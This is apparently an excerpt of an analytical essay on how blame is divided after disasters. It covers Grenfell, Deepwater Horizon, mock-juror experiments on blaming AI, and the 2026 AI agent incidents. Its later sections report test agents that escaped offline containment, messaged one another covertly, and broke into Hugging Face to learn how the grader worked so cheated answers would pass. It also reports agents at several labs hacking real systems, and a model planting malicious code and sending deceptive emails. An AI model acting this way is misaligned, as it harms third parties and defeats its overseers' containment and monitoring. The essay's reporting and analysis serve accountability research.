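On 14 June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. It began in a kitchen appliance and spread up the outside of the building through flammable cladding and insulation added during a refurbishment. The public inquiry lasted seven years and cost £200 million.

After the Grenfell Tower fire, nearly everyone involved blamed somebody else. Butler (2024), in *This much evidence, still no charges*, describes a diagram that the inquiry's lead lawyer, Richard Millett, showed in his closing statement and called a "spider's web of blame". Arrows between the council, the testing bodies, the architects, the manufacturers and the builders showed who was blaming whom. The insulation maker Kingspan said that its product made up only 5% of the tower's insulation and that the builders had used the product without Kingspan's knowledge. According to ITV's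 *Grenfell Tower final report* (2024), Kingspan also stressed that it had not made the cladding, which the inquiry considered the main reason the fire spread so fast.

The final report, published in September 2024, found "systematic dishonesty" among the firms that made and sold the cladding and insulation, and it held the contractors and subcontractors responsible to a considerable degree. It also criticised the council, successive governments and the organisation that managed the building. The evidence included an internal memo in which a manager at Arconic, the cladding's manufacturer, asked what a supplier's responsibility would be if a fire killed 60 or 70 people. The report did not accept that the failure was too complicated for anyone to be at fault. Families had feared that the inquiry would spread the blame so widely that nobody would be accountable, and Butler thinks it avoided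 this.

Criminal punishment has been much slower. On 30 September 2026 police sent prosecutors their full files on 54 people and 20 companies and other organisations. The possible charges include corporate manslaughter, gross negligence manslaughter, fraud and misconduct in public office, according to Hits Radio's *Grenfell fire investigators pass files on 20 firms and 54 people*. Prosecutors have promised to decide before the tenth anniversary in June 2027, according to Reuters' *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire* (2026). They have not yet announced any charges over the fire. Law360's *Grenfell Prosecutors Face Difficult Path From Inquiry To Trial* reports that lawyers expect difficulty because there could be many defendants and the chains of responsibility are complicated.

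English law used to make such cases even harder. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left a Belgian port with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company, but the manslaughter case against it collapsed because prosecutors had to show that one senior person was personally guilty and could not add together the smaller failings of several people. Parliament changed this in 2007. Courts can now convict an organisation of corporate manslaughter if a gross failure in the way it was run caused a death and its senior managers played a substantial part in that failure. The new offence solves part of Thompson's problem, although the penalty is usually a fine and most companies convicted so far have been fairly small.

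### When the government takes the blame

Before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the oil industry's regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had to both promote offshore drilling and make it safe. It had granted so many exceptions and overlooked so many violations that Thompson thinks its officials may be as responsible for the disaster as many people at BP. Its director resigned five weeks after the explosion, and the government abolished the agency and divided its work among three new ones, so that different officials would lease the sea bed, enforce safety rules and collect the revenue. Thompson approves of separating the duties but notes that the new regulators still came from the same circles as the people they regulated.

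Breaking up an agency is a quick, low-risk way for politicians to show that they have acted. Victims rarely get money from the government for weak regulation, because American law protects federal agencies from most lawsuits over policy judgments.

After Grenfell, blame reached the British government late and did little damage to the ministers concerned. A coroner had recommended clearer fire safety guidance after a cladding fire killed six people in 2009. The housing ministry, under political pressure to reduce regulation, did not act properly on the advice. Two of the former ministers whom Butler criticises received seats in the House of Lords before the inquiry finished. Designing Buildings' *Grenfell investigation files passed to CPS* (2026) lists the ministry among the organisations in the police files. On the day police submitted the files, the current housing secretary said the government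 had failed in its "fundamental duty".

Whether voters would blame a government for failing to regulate AI depends partly on whether they can tell who was in charge. Powell and Whitten (1993) compared elections in 19 countries and found that voters punished governments for a bad economy more reliably where it was clear who controlled policy. Party loyalty also affects blame. In an experiment about Hurricane Katrina, Malhotra and Kuo (2008) found that people blamed officials from the opposing party more when they knew the officials' parties, but judged more fairly when they also knew each official's job.

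American officials disagree about AI oversight. Treasury Secretary Bessent wants labs to pay for the harm they do, Senators Hawley and Murphy want criminal penalties, and many Republican senators worry more about falling behind China. Legislators would quickly blame one another after a disaster, because those who had called for stricter rules could quote their own warnings against those who had opposed the rules. But many voters might just believe their own side.

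Voters would find it easier to decide whom to blame if officials had ignored a specific warning and one party had controlled both Congress and the White House at the time. A federal ban on state AI laws, like the one the Senate rejected in 2025, would also shift blame toward federal officials, because they could no longer say that the states had been free to act. Without such a ban, a governor and a president could each blame the other.

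Congress has not given any federal agency the job of approving AI models before release, so legislators would have trouble repeating what happened to the drilling regulator. They might instead blame the officials who supervised the payments company, even if those officials knew almost nothing about AI agents.

Fear of this blame may not make governments prepare much better. Healy and Malhotra (2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. A politician who supports strict AI rules would annoy the industry immediately and might get no credit if the rules prevented a disaster.

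### What would happen to the blame for the deleted records

On this view, everyone involved in the invented incident would have a partly true story. The lab would point to the permissions, the contractor to its instructions, the payments company to the agent, and the operator to the missing colleagues. Congress would appoint a commission along party lines. Two years later, some members would blame the lab and the lack of federal rules, while others would blame the payments company and its bank regulators. By then the payments company might be bankrupt, and most of the people who made the decisions would have moved to other jobs. The list of failings would be long, but no single person would have caused them, and probably no one would be convicted.

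This view is a believable forecast of the politics and the criminal cases, but it is much less convincing about money. Civil courts can divide fault between several defendants, so they don't need a single culprit, and an inquiry that criticises many companies gives victims' lawyers more companies to sue. BP paid tens of billions of dollars for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, although three companies shared the fault. The financial crisis had many causes, yet the rating agency Standard & Poor's agreed to pay $1.375 billion in 2015 for its role, and Moody's agreed to pay about $864 million two years later. Even the Grenfell defendants, who blamed one another for years, contributed to a £150 million settlement with survivors and bereaved families.

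The shops and workers could still end up with nothing, but more likely because of the rule on purely financial losses than because of the number of parties. That rule would protect the lab even if everyone agreed that it was to blame.

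## Do people blame the machine, and where does that blame go?

Many people's first reaction to a disaster caused by an AI agent may be to blame the agent. But an agent has no money and cannot go to prison, so if anybody is to pay or be punished, it has to be a person or a company. The four forecasts differ on where the blame would go. In 2026, two groups of researchers tested how people judge AI agents, and older experiments on driverless cars and corporate defendants help explain their results.

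### An AI that hacked a bank

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), fifty people recruited online from Britain and the United States read a story about a user who asks a widely used AI to "generate money quickly". The AI decides on its own to hack hundreds of bank accounts, and the bank and its customers lose millions of dollars. Participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100, giving the AI an average of 78.4 and the user 45.

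The order of blame reversed when Brown chose the method. In a second study, some participants read that he had told the AI to make money by breaking into the bank's accounts. They rated the AI's blame at 47.4 and Brown's at 86.7. Others read that Brown had only mentioned wanting money for a political campaign, and that the AI had hacked the bank after working out that money would increase its own influence. They blamed the AI about as much as readers of the original story had, and still rated Brown's blame at 49, although he had not asked the AI to do anything.

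Carro and Lagnado think people mainly blame whoever freely chose the harmful act, even if somebody else carried it out. That explains the reversal well, but it doesn't explain the 49 for Brown as well, and some participants may simply have wanted to blame a human.

The researchers then swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instructions and Brown did the hacking. In another study, they added the company that developed the AI. About 160 people took part in each of these studies.

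| What happened in the story | AI | Brown | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown asked for money and the AI chose to hack | 74 | 50 | |
| Brown told the AI to hack | 47 | 87 | |
| The AI asked for money and Brown chose to hack | 26 | 94 | |
| The AI told Brown to hack | 57 | 87 | |
| Brown asked for money, the AI chose to hack, and the developer had not tested it properly | 68 | 36 | 82 |
| Brown told the AI to hack, and the developer had ignored its own test results | 49 | 88 | 78 |

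Participants judged Brown more harshly than the AI for the same conduct. Brown received 94 for choosing to hack, and the AI received 74. The gap was wider for obeying an order to hack, with 87 for Brown and 47 for the AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people expect a human to refuse such an order but see an obedient AI as more like a tool.

### Adding the developer

When the AI chose to hack, participants blamed the developer even more than the AI, and more than twice as much as Brown, even though Brown had left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping. Brown's blame score was 50 when the story left out the developer and 36 when it included the developer. That drop was barely statistically significant, and the AI's score did not change significantly. Participants could give every party a high score, so blaming the developer did not require them to blame Brown less.

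The developer's two ratings are close, at 82 for failing to test properly and 78 for ignoring what its tests had found. The second story also had a criminal user, who may have drawn some of the blame, so the close ratings don't show that people think the two failures are equally bad. Participants did think the developer who had seen the results was better able to foresee the harm (81 against 62).

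In a final study, the AI in the story had two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the AI chose the crime, participants gave the tool 79, the model 70 and Brown 28. This could matter when one company trains a model and another builds an agent around it, although the story mentioned no companies.

Carro and Lagnado see their results as evidence against Matthias's responsibility gap. Participants blamed both the AI and its developer heavily, which is evidence that people don't feel such a gap. But Matthias's argument was about whether the blame would be fair, which a survey cannot settle.

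### What mock jurors did with the AI's share

In an American trial, the shares of fault have to add up to 100%, and the AI cannot have one. Nguyen and colleagues designed their experiment around this problem. They recruited 199 Americans to act as jurors and taught them a simplified legal test of fault. Each juror judged two of four stories, all of which had a victim who lost $100,000, a user, and a company that had developed and deployed the AI:

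- A fan makes fake recordings of an influencer's voice, one of them with AI, and a scammer uses one to convince her husband that she has been kidnapped.
- A man with a kidney condition follows an AI's diet plan and a friend's advice to fast, and ends up in hospital.
- An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI, which later reproduces long passages for strangers.
- A restaurant owner asks an AI to fix a slow website, and it deletes another business's records from the server they share.

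In the first phase, jurors could give the AI a share of the fault, and they did so in 97 of the 389 verdicts analysed (25%). The proportion was about 40% for the novel, 37% for the deleted records, 16% for the kidnapping and just under 10% for the diet. This pattern is fairly sensible, because the AI had clearly contributed to the loss of the novel and the records, whereas nobody knew whether the scammer had used the AI's recording, and the diet plan came with a warning to see a doctor. Jurors who thought AI had a mind were hardly more likely to blame it.

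Some jurors treated the AI as separate from its maker. One gave the AI 65% of the fault for the deleted records and saw no reason to blame the company, which "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI 35% but added that it could delete files only "if the parameters from the deployer allow it to".

In the second phase, the researchers told the jurors that an AI cannot be at fault in law and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors who had given identical verdicts on the novel did quite different things with the AI's 15%:

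| Verdict | Victim | AI company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, second verdict | 10% | 55% | 35% | |
| Juror B, second verdict | 12% | 47% | 41% | |
| Juror C, second verdict | 25% | 30% | 45% | |

Juror A gave the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. Juror B increased everybody's share in proportion. Juror C reduced the company's share and moved a lot of blame to the victim and the user.

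Nguyen and colleagues call the movement of blame to victims and users "leakage", and they measure it in two ways. The absolute measure counts any verdict in which the company did not take on the AI's whole share, ignoring small differences, so it counts Jurors B and C. On this measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, or 73%. It went to the user alone in 31 of them, to the victim alone in 23, and to both in 17. The proportional measure does not count jurors who only scaled up the remaining shares, so it counts Juror C but not Juror B. On this measure, blame leaked in 26 of 95 verdicts, or 27%. Two verdicts are excluded because they had given the AI all the fault, which left no other shares to scale up.

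The argument for the absolute measure is that an AI resembles an employee, and employers are normally liable for all of an employee's fault. In a 2021 Pennsylvania case, for example, a jury found an employee 19% at fault and the employer 45%, and the court held the employer liable for the combined 64%. But Juror B's method is also reasonable, because American courts often use it to divide the share of a defendant who cannot pay. The 27% is therefore the better estimate of how often jurors turned against victims and users. That is about 7% of all verdicts, because most jurors had not blamed the AI.

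The choice still affects how much the victim receives. Under the usual American rule, which deducts the victim's own share of the fault, the novelist could recover up to $90,000 under Juror A's split, $88,000 under Juror B's and $75,000 under Juror C's. The novelist might get less in practice, because more of the award would depend on the user's ability to pay. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for careless AI companies and users, which would let the victim collect the user's share from the company. It would not restore the money deducted for the victim's own share of the fault.

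All four victims had been careless. The author had emailed the novel as an ordinary file even though a publisher had suggested a safer method, and the owner of the deleted records had ignored two reminders to make backups. Jurors would probably shift less blame to a victim who had done nothing wrong.

### When jurors saw the money

In the third phase, jurors could see how their percentages would translate into dollars. Some also learned about a rule under which a victim gets nothing once their share of the fault reaches a threshold, which is 1% in a few American states and 50% in others. Nguyen and colleagues wanted to know whether jurors would adjust the facts to get the victim paid.

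Few did. Jurors who had learned about such a rule crossed its threshold in 10 of 258 verdicts, nine times in the victim's favour. Jurors in a comparison group who had not learned about one crossed the same threshold in 3 of 131. Overall, the rules made a result in the victim's favour an estimated 3.9 percentage points more likely, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to about 8 points.

The jurors who crossed a threshold never mentioned the money. One lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough for the victim to qualify for payment, and called this "a small adjustment". Another raised the company's share from 10% to 51% after assuming, though the story did not say so, that the company had assured the user the novel would be safe.

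### How jurors treat companies

Nguyen and colleagues did not tell jurors how rich any of the parties were, so their experiment cannot show whether jurors would blame a lab because it can afford to pay. Researchers have studied for decades how juries treat rich defendants, whom lawyers call "deep pockets". In *Responses to Corporate Versus Individual Wrongdoing*, Hans and Ermann (1989) gave mock jurors the same case with either a person or a corporation as the defendant. According to a review by Haselow, Despodova and colleagues (2026), jurors awarded the victims significantly more when the defendant was a corporation, and they also thought the corporation had more money.

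That result may arise because corporations are usually richer than individuals, or because people expect more of them. The experiments in *Differential Treatment of Corporate Defendants by Juries* (1997), published by the research organisation RAND, separated the two explanations. People on jury duty judged a poor individual, a wealthy individual, or a corporation with the same assets as the wealthy individual. In the first experiment, they were more likely to hold the corporation liable and awarded more against it.

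Hans reached a similar conclusion in *Business on Trial* (2000). According to Nguyen and colleagues, Hans found that jurors held companies to a higher standard of conduct than individuals, but found no support for the simple idea that they punish wealth. That fits the high ratings for the developer in Carro and Lagnado's study, which gave no information about the developer's wealth. Hans also found that jurors were suspicious of injured people who sue, which may help explain why some of Nguyen and colleagues' jurors moved the AI's blame to the victim.

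### Driverless cars

Experiments on driverless cars at first seem to contradict one another. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) gave people stories in which a car driven jointly by a human and a computer killed a pedestrian. In some stories, only one driver made a mistake, swerving into the pedestrian when the other would have driven safely past. People blamed that driver about equally whether it was the human or the computer.

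In other stories the human and the computer both made a mistake. One was heading for the pedestrian and the other failed to step in. People then blamed the computer less than the human. They also blamed it less than a computer driving alone, with a rating of 59.5 out of 100 with a human backup and 75.6 without one. These ratings combine blame for the car and blame for its manufacturer, so the manufacturer benefited too. Another study, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, found no such difference.

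Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, said in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* that lawsuits may put too little pressure on manufacturers if the public and perhaps the courts tend to excuse the technology. Governments may then have to set safety rules instead. The verdict in *Benavides v. Tesla* partly supports this concern, since the jury found the driver 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. But the jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which suggests it was not lenient toward the company.

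In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) got the opposite result. In two studies, of 198 and 317 people, participants blamed computers somewhat more than human drivers for the same crashes, even though they thought a computer was more likely than a human driver to make a mistake. The researchers suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard, but their evidence for this is thin.

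A difference in the stories participants read helps reconcile the two sets of results. The stories in the 2021 studies had only one driver, so participants had no careless human in the car to blame instead. Awad and colleagues found that computers receive less blame mainly when a human has also made a mistake. Another paper, *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, adds that people blame the driver even for crashes the driver could not reasonably have avoided.

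Henry Brown was also careless when he left the AI running, but he received much less blame than the AI. The most likely reason is that his obligation, in the Path Model's sense, was much less clear than a driver's. Everybody knows a driver has a duty to watch the road, but few people think of supervising a chatbot as a duty. An operator paid to watch an agent is in a position closer to the driver's.

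### Whether blaming an AI is useful

Blaming an AI may seem pointless or even harmful, because it can protect the people who built and used it from blame. Critics call this scapegoating. A hospital might say "the algorithm made the decision" after a harmful recommendation, even though its managers chose the algorithm and told doctors to follow it.

Killoran and Park take this danger seriously, and they agree that an AI cannot be responsible for anything, because it has no moral understanding and cannot make amends. But they think the public's blame contains useful information about what went wrong. In their view, the scapegoating theory suited older software, where investigators could find the faulty line of code and the programmer who wrote it. Faults in modern systems are harder to trace, so complaints about the machine may help investigators decide where to look.

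They sort these complaints into three kinds. Blame from *ignorance* comes from people who do not understand how the system works, which suggests that its makers failed to explain it or build in safeguards. Complaints of *diminished control* come from people who felt overruled or unable to intervene, which suggests that an organisation relied too heavily on automation. *Condemnation* comes from people who think the system crossed a moral line, for example by putting lives at risk, and it can point to the designers, the organisation that used the system and the regulators all at once. An operator who complained that the stop button came too late to matter would be describing diminished control, and an investigator could then ask who designed the night shift.

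The juror who gave the AI 65% of the fault and excused its maker did what the critics fear. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the developer more than the AI, because the story told them what the developer had done wrong. Blaming the machine therefore seems most likely to protect a company when the public knows little about its behavior. Killoran and Park's argument depends on somebody investigating the complaints, and they do not test whether investigators who used their three kinds would find the right cause more often.

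### From short stories to a disaster

Real jurors would hear much more than these participants did. Both 2026 experiments used short fictional stories that presented the facts as settled and included no arguments from lawyers. After a disaster, the companies would dispute the facts. A victim's lawyer would argue that the agent was the lab's product and that the lab should answer for all of the agent's fault, while the lab's lawyer would talk about the user's mistakes. Participants also judged alone, but Franklin and colleagues expect news coverage and discussion with other people to magnify small differences in blame, so a slight majority view could become a strong one in a jury room.

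The samples were small and not very representative. Nguyen and colleagues accepted only people with a university degree, which would exclude most of a real jury pool. The biggest loss in either experiment was a few million dollars, and nobody has tested how people would divide the blame for a disaster with thousands of victims. Participants also had no chief executive to blame, so the experiments don't test the forecast that the public would want to punish a leader.

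They are more useful for deciding between the operator and the lab. In the invented incident, nobody told the agent to delete real records, so many people would probably blame the agent, and also the lab once they heard about the test results. The operator would get more blame than Brown did, because watching the agent was the operator's job. The shops and workers had not been careless, so jurors would have little reason to shift the agent's share of the blame to them. Jurors would find it much easier to blame the payments company and its contractor.

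Suppose jurors first wanted to give the agent 20% of the fault, the payments company 40%, the contractor 20%, the lab 16% and the operator 4%. If they gave all of the agent's share to the lab, as Juror A would, the lab would be 36% at fault and owe $3.6 billion of the $10 billion loss. If they scaled up the other parties' shares in proportion, as Juror B would, the lab would be 20% at fault and owe $2 billion. This assumes that each party owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the two methods would cost the lab the same, because it would have to cover whatever the other parties could not pay.

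## What the AI agent incidents of 2026 showed

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Politicians, lawyers and companies then had to decide whom to blame for a real failure, not one invented for mock jurors. Over the next few months, OpenAI and other labs admitted to more break-ins. None of these incidents was a disaster, but they are the best available test of the four forecasts.

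### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was trying to measure how well its newest models could hack. It gave agents a set of hacking problems, some of which may have had no solution, and left off the safeguards it uses in its products. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and offline, but they found ways to leave each other messages and to reach the internet.

OpenAI later asked two outside groups to examine a week of this activity: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They counted 1,200 agents that exchanged about 70,000 messages, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). About 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

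The agents had already found a way to produce correct answers by cheating. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated marking worked, so they could make the answers look legitimate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the test did not check how an agent had reached an answer, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

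The main attack lasted about two and a half days and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed it first. Its security staff stopped the intruders and used AI tools to reconstruct their actions from more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no sign that they had altered any public models. It had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not yet know whose agents were responsible.

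The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July it discovered that the attackers were its own agents. OpenAI says one of its own security alerts led to the discovery. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, instead alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after hearing about the attack from Hugging Face. OpenAI took about a week to notice in both versions, but the difference matters because a company that catches its own failure looks more careful than one that hears about it from the victim.

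### OpenAI's explanation

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) admitted that its models had carried out the attack. The statement's title presented OpenAI and Hugging Face as partners addressing a "security incident", and the statement ended with a quotation from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thanking OpenAI for its collaboration. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow goal and said they had exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software.

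OpenAI was franker in August, writing that the incident "should never have occurred" and that it should have responded to some of the early signs. In late May, one team had seen some unauthorised internet access and an agent using the message board. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not realise the agents were communicating with one another. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on the company's technical findings, a monitoring tool had also flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but OpenAI let the run continue.

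OpenAI already had monitors that read an agent's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had not used them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI thus came close to admitting that it had what the Path Model calls the capacity to prevent the harm. The monitors, like the seat belts in the driving experiment, were a precaution that was easy to identify afterwards.

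In its August account, OpenAI attributed the attack to problems in training, nearly impossible tasks, and missing safeguards, and did not blame any individual employee. It called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, said that agents had taken "dangerous actions that no human directed", and warned that other companies would face the same risks. That warning is reasonable, because other labs' agents had also broken into outside systems, but it also makes OpenAI's failure look like the whole industry's problem. An outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI intended this, which is the difficulty Boerbaitz raised about blame avoidance in general.

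### The states and Congress

Fifteen state attorneys general, led by Brenna Bird of Iowa, wrote to OpenAI at the beginning of August. All were Republicans (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). In its announcement, Bird's office blamed "OpenAI, led by Sam Altman" for a "complete lack of oversight and transparency" and accused the company of having "unleashed" an experimental model (Iowa Attorney General, 2026, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*). OpenAI had not released the model to anyone, so "unleashed" made a failure of containment sound like a deliberate choice.

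The group told OpenAI to keep all records of the incident, to protect employees who reported unlawful or harmful conduct, and to stop this kind of testing until it could show the tests were safe. It also suggested that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

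Alabama went further and issued a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, on 20 August. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced it four days later, again describing OpenAI as "led by Sam Altman". The subpoena relied only on the state's consumer protection law. One of its sixteen requests was for the name of every employee who had ever raised a safety concern about any model test, as The Next Web reported in *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. If the answers show that staff had warned their managers about these tests, the state could blame OpenAI's leaders by arguing that they knew of the danger and went ahead.

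Consumer protection law is an unusual basis for investigating a hacking incident, since legislators wrote it mainly to stop companies from cheating customers. Attorneys general used it because they had few other legal options. Ashley Taylor, a lawyer who specialises in regulatory investigations, said that attorneys general were acting as de facto AI regulators in the absence of a federal law, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *OpenAI Subpoenaed Over Hugging Face Attack*.

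Senator Hawley opened his investigation in September, citing "new, disturbing evidence". He accused OpenAI of having "redacted many important details", according to the Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*. In his letter to Altman, he also linked the attack to experts' warnings that AI could threaten human existence, Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026).

Democrats were just as critical. Senator Richard Blumenthal complained in a letter that OpenAI had reportedly given the outside investigators data on only one week of the agents' activity (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). He also cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts by agents on an abandoned German website. Representative Greg Casar told OpenAI that its answers to his questions were insufficient. Unusually, the letter his office released also criticized the outside software that OpenAI had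 relied on.

The parties agreed here, unlike on the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, probably because blaming OpenAI did not require either to give up an established position. That could change if Congress had to vote on a remedy.

### Hugging Face's decision not to sue

Hugging Face had the most obvious legal claim, but it chose not to sue. Delangue told CNN that the attack was a crime but that the company lacked the resources to sue. He instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarized an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Gabriel Weil told the magazine that a negligence claim had plausible grounds, because OpenAI could have used stronger containment and more monitoring.

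The companies also had reasons to stay on good terms. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, and after the attack it gave Hugging Face's security team access to AI models that it restricts to trusted users. A lawsuit could have taken years and damaged that relationship. The threat of lawsuits pressured Equifax, but the Hugging Face case shows that a victim who can sue may still prefer a private deal.

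On 29 September a nonprofit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said it sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST wants a court order barring OpenAI from accessing other people's computers without permission, whether directly or through agents, and is not asking for damages.

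LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law and that doing so was also an unfair business practice. Its case relies on the California law that stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. Whitmer said he wants the courts to connect such harms "back to a responsible human" or company (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

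OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". One difficulty for LASST is that it has to show that the attack injured LASST itself. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public. This might be enough, because California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

The second difficulty is that the computer crime law requires OpenAI to have acted knowingly. LASST alleges that employees or officers either knew about the break-in or were wilfully blind to it. The ban on the autonomy defence removes one of OpenAI's excuses, but it does not prove that anybody at the company knew. Federal prosecutors would have much the same difficulty proving intent.

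The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed at the end of September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents about safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

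### California's suit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought the most serious case so far over the attack. He sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, but not Altman or any other executive. Florida had named Altman in its June lawsuit, filed before the attack.

Bonta's lawyers blame OpenAI rather than its agents. They write that talk of "rogue" AI evokes science fiction and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. They blame a company culture that put growth ahead of safety, and allege that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. The other targets included the software library RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, according to Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI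 over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026).

One of the state's two legal claims is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable danger or interference that affects a whole community. A state can ask a court to end a public nuisance without proving how much any particular victim lost. This avoids the rule on purely financial losses, which could defeat the claims of the shops and workers in the invented incident, but a court order to make testing safer would not replace the workers' lost wages.

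In its other claim, for unfair competition, California alleges that OpenAI broke the law and misled the public about how carefully it contained and monitored its tests. As in many of the earlier cases against executives, prosecutors accused the defendant of deception as well as of running a risk.

The state wants up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant, along with orders to change OpenAI's practices and return money (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The total would depend on what the court counted as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control, the two defendants would owe up to $400,000 between them, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted every misleading statement that reached a customer, the total could be very large. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for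 each misleading communication about its pelvic mesh implants.

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab had found, and pointed to its technical report, the outside investigation and its new safeguards. As in the tugboat case, the fact that other labs had incidents too would not excuse carelessness. OpenAI's incident was also larger than the others that had become public, and the FTC was investigating Anthropic as well.

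### The incidents at Irregular

Three labs had a contractor to point to. Irregular, the firm that tests models for hacking ability, had set up exercises in which agents were supposed to attack fictional targets offline. The machines were actually connected to the internet, and the agents broke into real systems. The labs disclosed this within about a week of one another and described the error differently:

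| Lab | Its description of the error | What its models did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A "misunderstanding" with Irregular | Broke into three organisations, and in one case published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems |
| OpenAI | A "misconfiguration" by Irregular | Broke into a website that had the same name as the fictional target |
| Meta | A misconfiguration by Irregular | Exploited a security flaw in another company's service |

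Anthropic's wording suggests that both sides made a mistake, while OpenAI and Meta attribute the error to Irregular. Irregular controlled the test machines, but the labs chose the contractor, gave it models that could hack, and could have checked for themselves that the machines were offline. Meta said it learned of the break-in only from Irregular, according to Maundrill (2026), in *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*.

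Irregular did not publicly blame its clients in return. A spokesperson called the three labs' cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and stressed that no agent had escaped from a sealed test or done anything sophisticated. The firm promised a paper on how to run such tests safely. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that it would not say whether the same flaw had affected other clients. Calling the attacks unsophisticated makes the agents sound less alarming, but it also makes the failure to disconnect the machines look like a more basic mistake.

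Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had also hacked other companies. Martin and Maundrill connect only the other three labs with Irregular.

In a separate test, a government body, Britain's AI Security Institute, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 model internet access. The model planted malicious code in a real software project and sent deceptive emails to the project's developers. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". That description treats the model as a wrongdoer, although people had chosen to give it internet access.

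Security specialists mostly blamed people. Javvad Malik of the training company KnowBe4 told Maundrill that people had given the AI its tools, objective and internet access. Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio thought three such similar cases meant either a publicity stunt or inattention during testing.

Some commentary shifted the focus to who ran Irregular. Effort's *A Single Firm is Behind OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta Hacking Scandals* (2026) called it an "Israeli Effective Altruist firm" and listed its founders' links to charities and donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has funded much AI safety work. The article argued that the labs and their allies were using stories about rogue agents to distract the public from their own mistakes.

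That argument is partly right, since people did set up the tests and leave the machines online. The location of Irregular's offices might matter to an American court that wanted evidence or witnesses. But neither the firm's nationality nor its founders' charitable work helps explain why a test machine was connected to the internet. These details encourage readers to look for a hidden motive behind what all three labs described as an error, and the article offers no evidence that Irregular wanted the agents to attack real targets.

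### The Australian Medicare breach

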